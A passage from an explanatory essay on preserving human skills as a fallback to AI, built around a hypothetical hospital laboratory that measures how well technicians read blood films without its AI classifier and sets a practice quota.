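| US airline training rules | Manual flying after certain failures | Yes | Instructors, in a simulator |
| DORA | A tested plan for leaving a supplier | Yes | The firm, subject to inspection |

CISA has started pilot assessments under CI Fortify and plans to add staff, according to a press report reposted on longform.social. Airline pilots are currently the only group in the table who must regularly demonstrate the manual skill itself.

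### A laboratory measures its dependence

A hypothetical example shows what a hospital could do without waiting for the law. Its laboratory examines 480 blood films (smears of blood on glass slides) a day, and about one in ten contains abnormal cells. An AI component sorts the cells in a photograph of each film, and a technician takes two and a half minutes to confirm the result. Together they miss 2 per cent of abnormal films. Doctors need 120 of each day's results urgently, while the rest can wait two days. The hospital decides that it could tolerate missing 5 per cent of abnormal films in an emergency.

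The laboratory first tests its equipment without the AI by disconnecting it on a quiet Sunday, and finds that the reporting software rejects any result without an AI reading attached. The supplier takes a week to fix this. In a real outage, the laboratory could not have reported results through the software during that week.

Next, the laboratory tests its 12 technicians. They read films by hand without seeing the AI's answers, and a senior colleague compares their readings with the AI's before any result goes to a doctor. They also read 200 stored abnormal films, mixed with normal ones, whose correct readings the laboratory already knows. On average they read six films an hour and miss 12 per cent of the abnormal ones.

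With four people at microscopes for ten hours a day, the laboratory can read 240 films a day by hand. It reads the urgent films first, which leaves time for 120 of the day's 360 routine ones. After three days without the AI, the oldest unread film has waited two days. The laboratory therefore reads fast enough to get through a three-day outage, but its staff make too many mistakes from the first hour.

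The laboratory randomly assigns technicians to read 0, 10, 20 or 40 films a week by hand, then repeats the test after three months to find out how much practice would help. The last column shows the extra work each quota would require if all 12 technicians had it.

| Films by hand per technician each week | Films read per hour | Abnormal films missed | Days the laboratory can run | Extra staff hours a week |
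|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 8% | 3.6 | 12 |
| 20 | 8 | 5% | 4.5 | 20 |
| 40 | 8.5 | 4% | 5.1 | 36 |

The laboratory sets a quota of 20 films a week, the smallest that meets its limit on errors. This is 7 per cent of all films and takes up about half of a full-time job. The laboratory also arranges to send films to a hospital with a different supplier if an outage lasts longer than four days.

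With only three technicians in each group, differences between people could easily hide or mimic the effect of practice. Pooling results from several laboratories would give a more reliable answer. People also tend to take extra care in a test, so the laboratory would be wise to leave a margin for a higher error rate in a real outage. It should repeat the test every year, because experienced technicians retire and new ones may never have worked without the AI.

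### When the machine is better than the people

Practice can harm patients if the AI is more accurate than the technicians. In the example, the technicians read 12,480 films a year by hand for practice, about 1,248 of them abnormal. If those results went straight to doctors, the technicians would miss 5 per cent of the abnormal films instead of the AI's 2 per cent, or about 37 more a year.

The practice helps during outages, when technicians read 320 films a day without the AI, 32 of them abnormal. Practised technicians miss 5 per cent of the abnormal films instead of 12 per cent, so about two fewer patients a day have a result missed. But the practice would prevent more misses than it caused only if the AI were unavailable for at least 17 days a year. Going by ChatGPT's recent record, it would be unavailable for about 32 hours a year.

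The objection is therefore right about unchecked practice. But the technicians can record their own reading before seeing the AI's, and a colleague can settle any disagreement. Hardly any of the 37 extra misses would then reach a doctor, so practice would take working time rather than harm patients' health. Results might even improve, since the technicians may notice some cells that the AI misreads. However, they may read less carefully if they know the AI will check their work.

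A second reading isn't possible when an action takes effect at once, as in surgery or driving, so people have to practice on simulators instead. The laboratory's stored films can serve as a simulator because a mistake on one harms nobody, and they cost little. A flight simulator costs far more, but an airline can share it among hundreds of pilots.

A backup machine can do work that people would otherwise have to do by hand. The laboratory might keep an older analyser that counts blood cells and flags unusual samples by fixed rules. During an outage, technicians would examine only the flagged films, so they could keep going for longer. On a power grid, the backup has to be automatic because people are too slow. A backup must not share the main system's model, power supply or network. It also needs its own drills, because an unused machine can break without anyone noticing.

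People need to preserve only the skills to recognise that the system has failed, keep others safe until a backup starts, and rebuild the function if the system never comes back. Every technician in the laboratory might practise recognising acute leukaemia, which needs urgent diagnosis, while a few specialists kept up the rarer classifications. That would reduce the quota for everyone else. The laboratory would need several specialists, preferably in different places, so that losing one would not leave it without an expert, as happened at the accounting firm.

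People can keep a fallback and still defer to a better machine in ordinary work. If technicians' corrections make the AI's readings worse on average, the hospital should leave those readings alone and reserve the technicians' skill for outages and drills. Mitchell and colleagues dispute the further expectation that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. They argue that no system has demonstrated this, and that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. People would need a fallback even for an AI that never made mistakes, because it could still lose power.

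The hospital may still decide that a fallback isn't worth maintaining. If the AI only chose the order in which technicians read routine films, they could read them in order of arrival without any practice. If the AI were the only way to detect some disease, practice couldn't replace it, and the money would be better spent on a second, independent machine. The decision is hardest for functions that people can still perform, but much worse than the AI. For these, the hospital has to compare the cost of practice with the harm from outages, which it can't do until it has measured how well its staff work without the AI.
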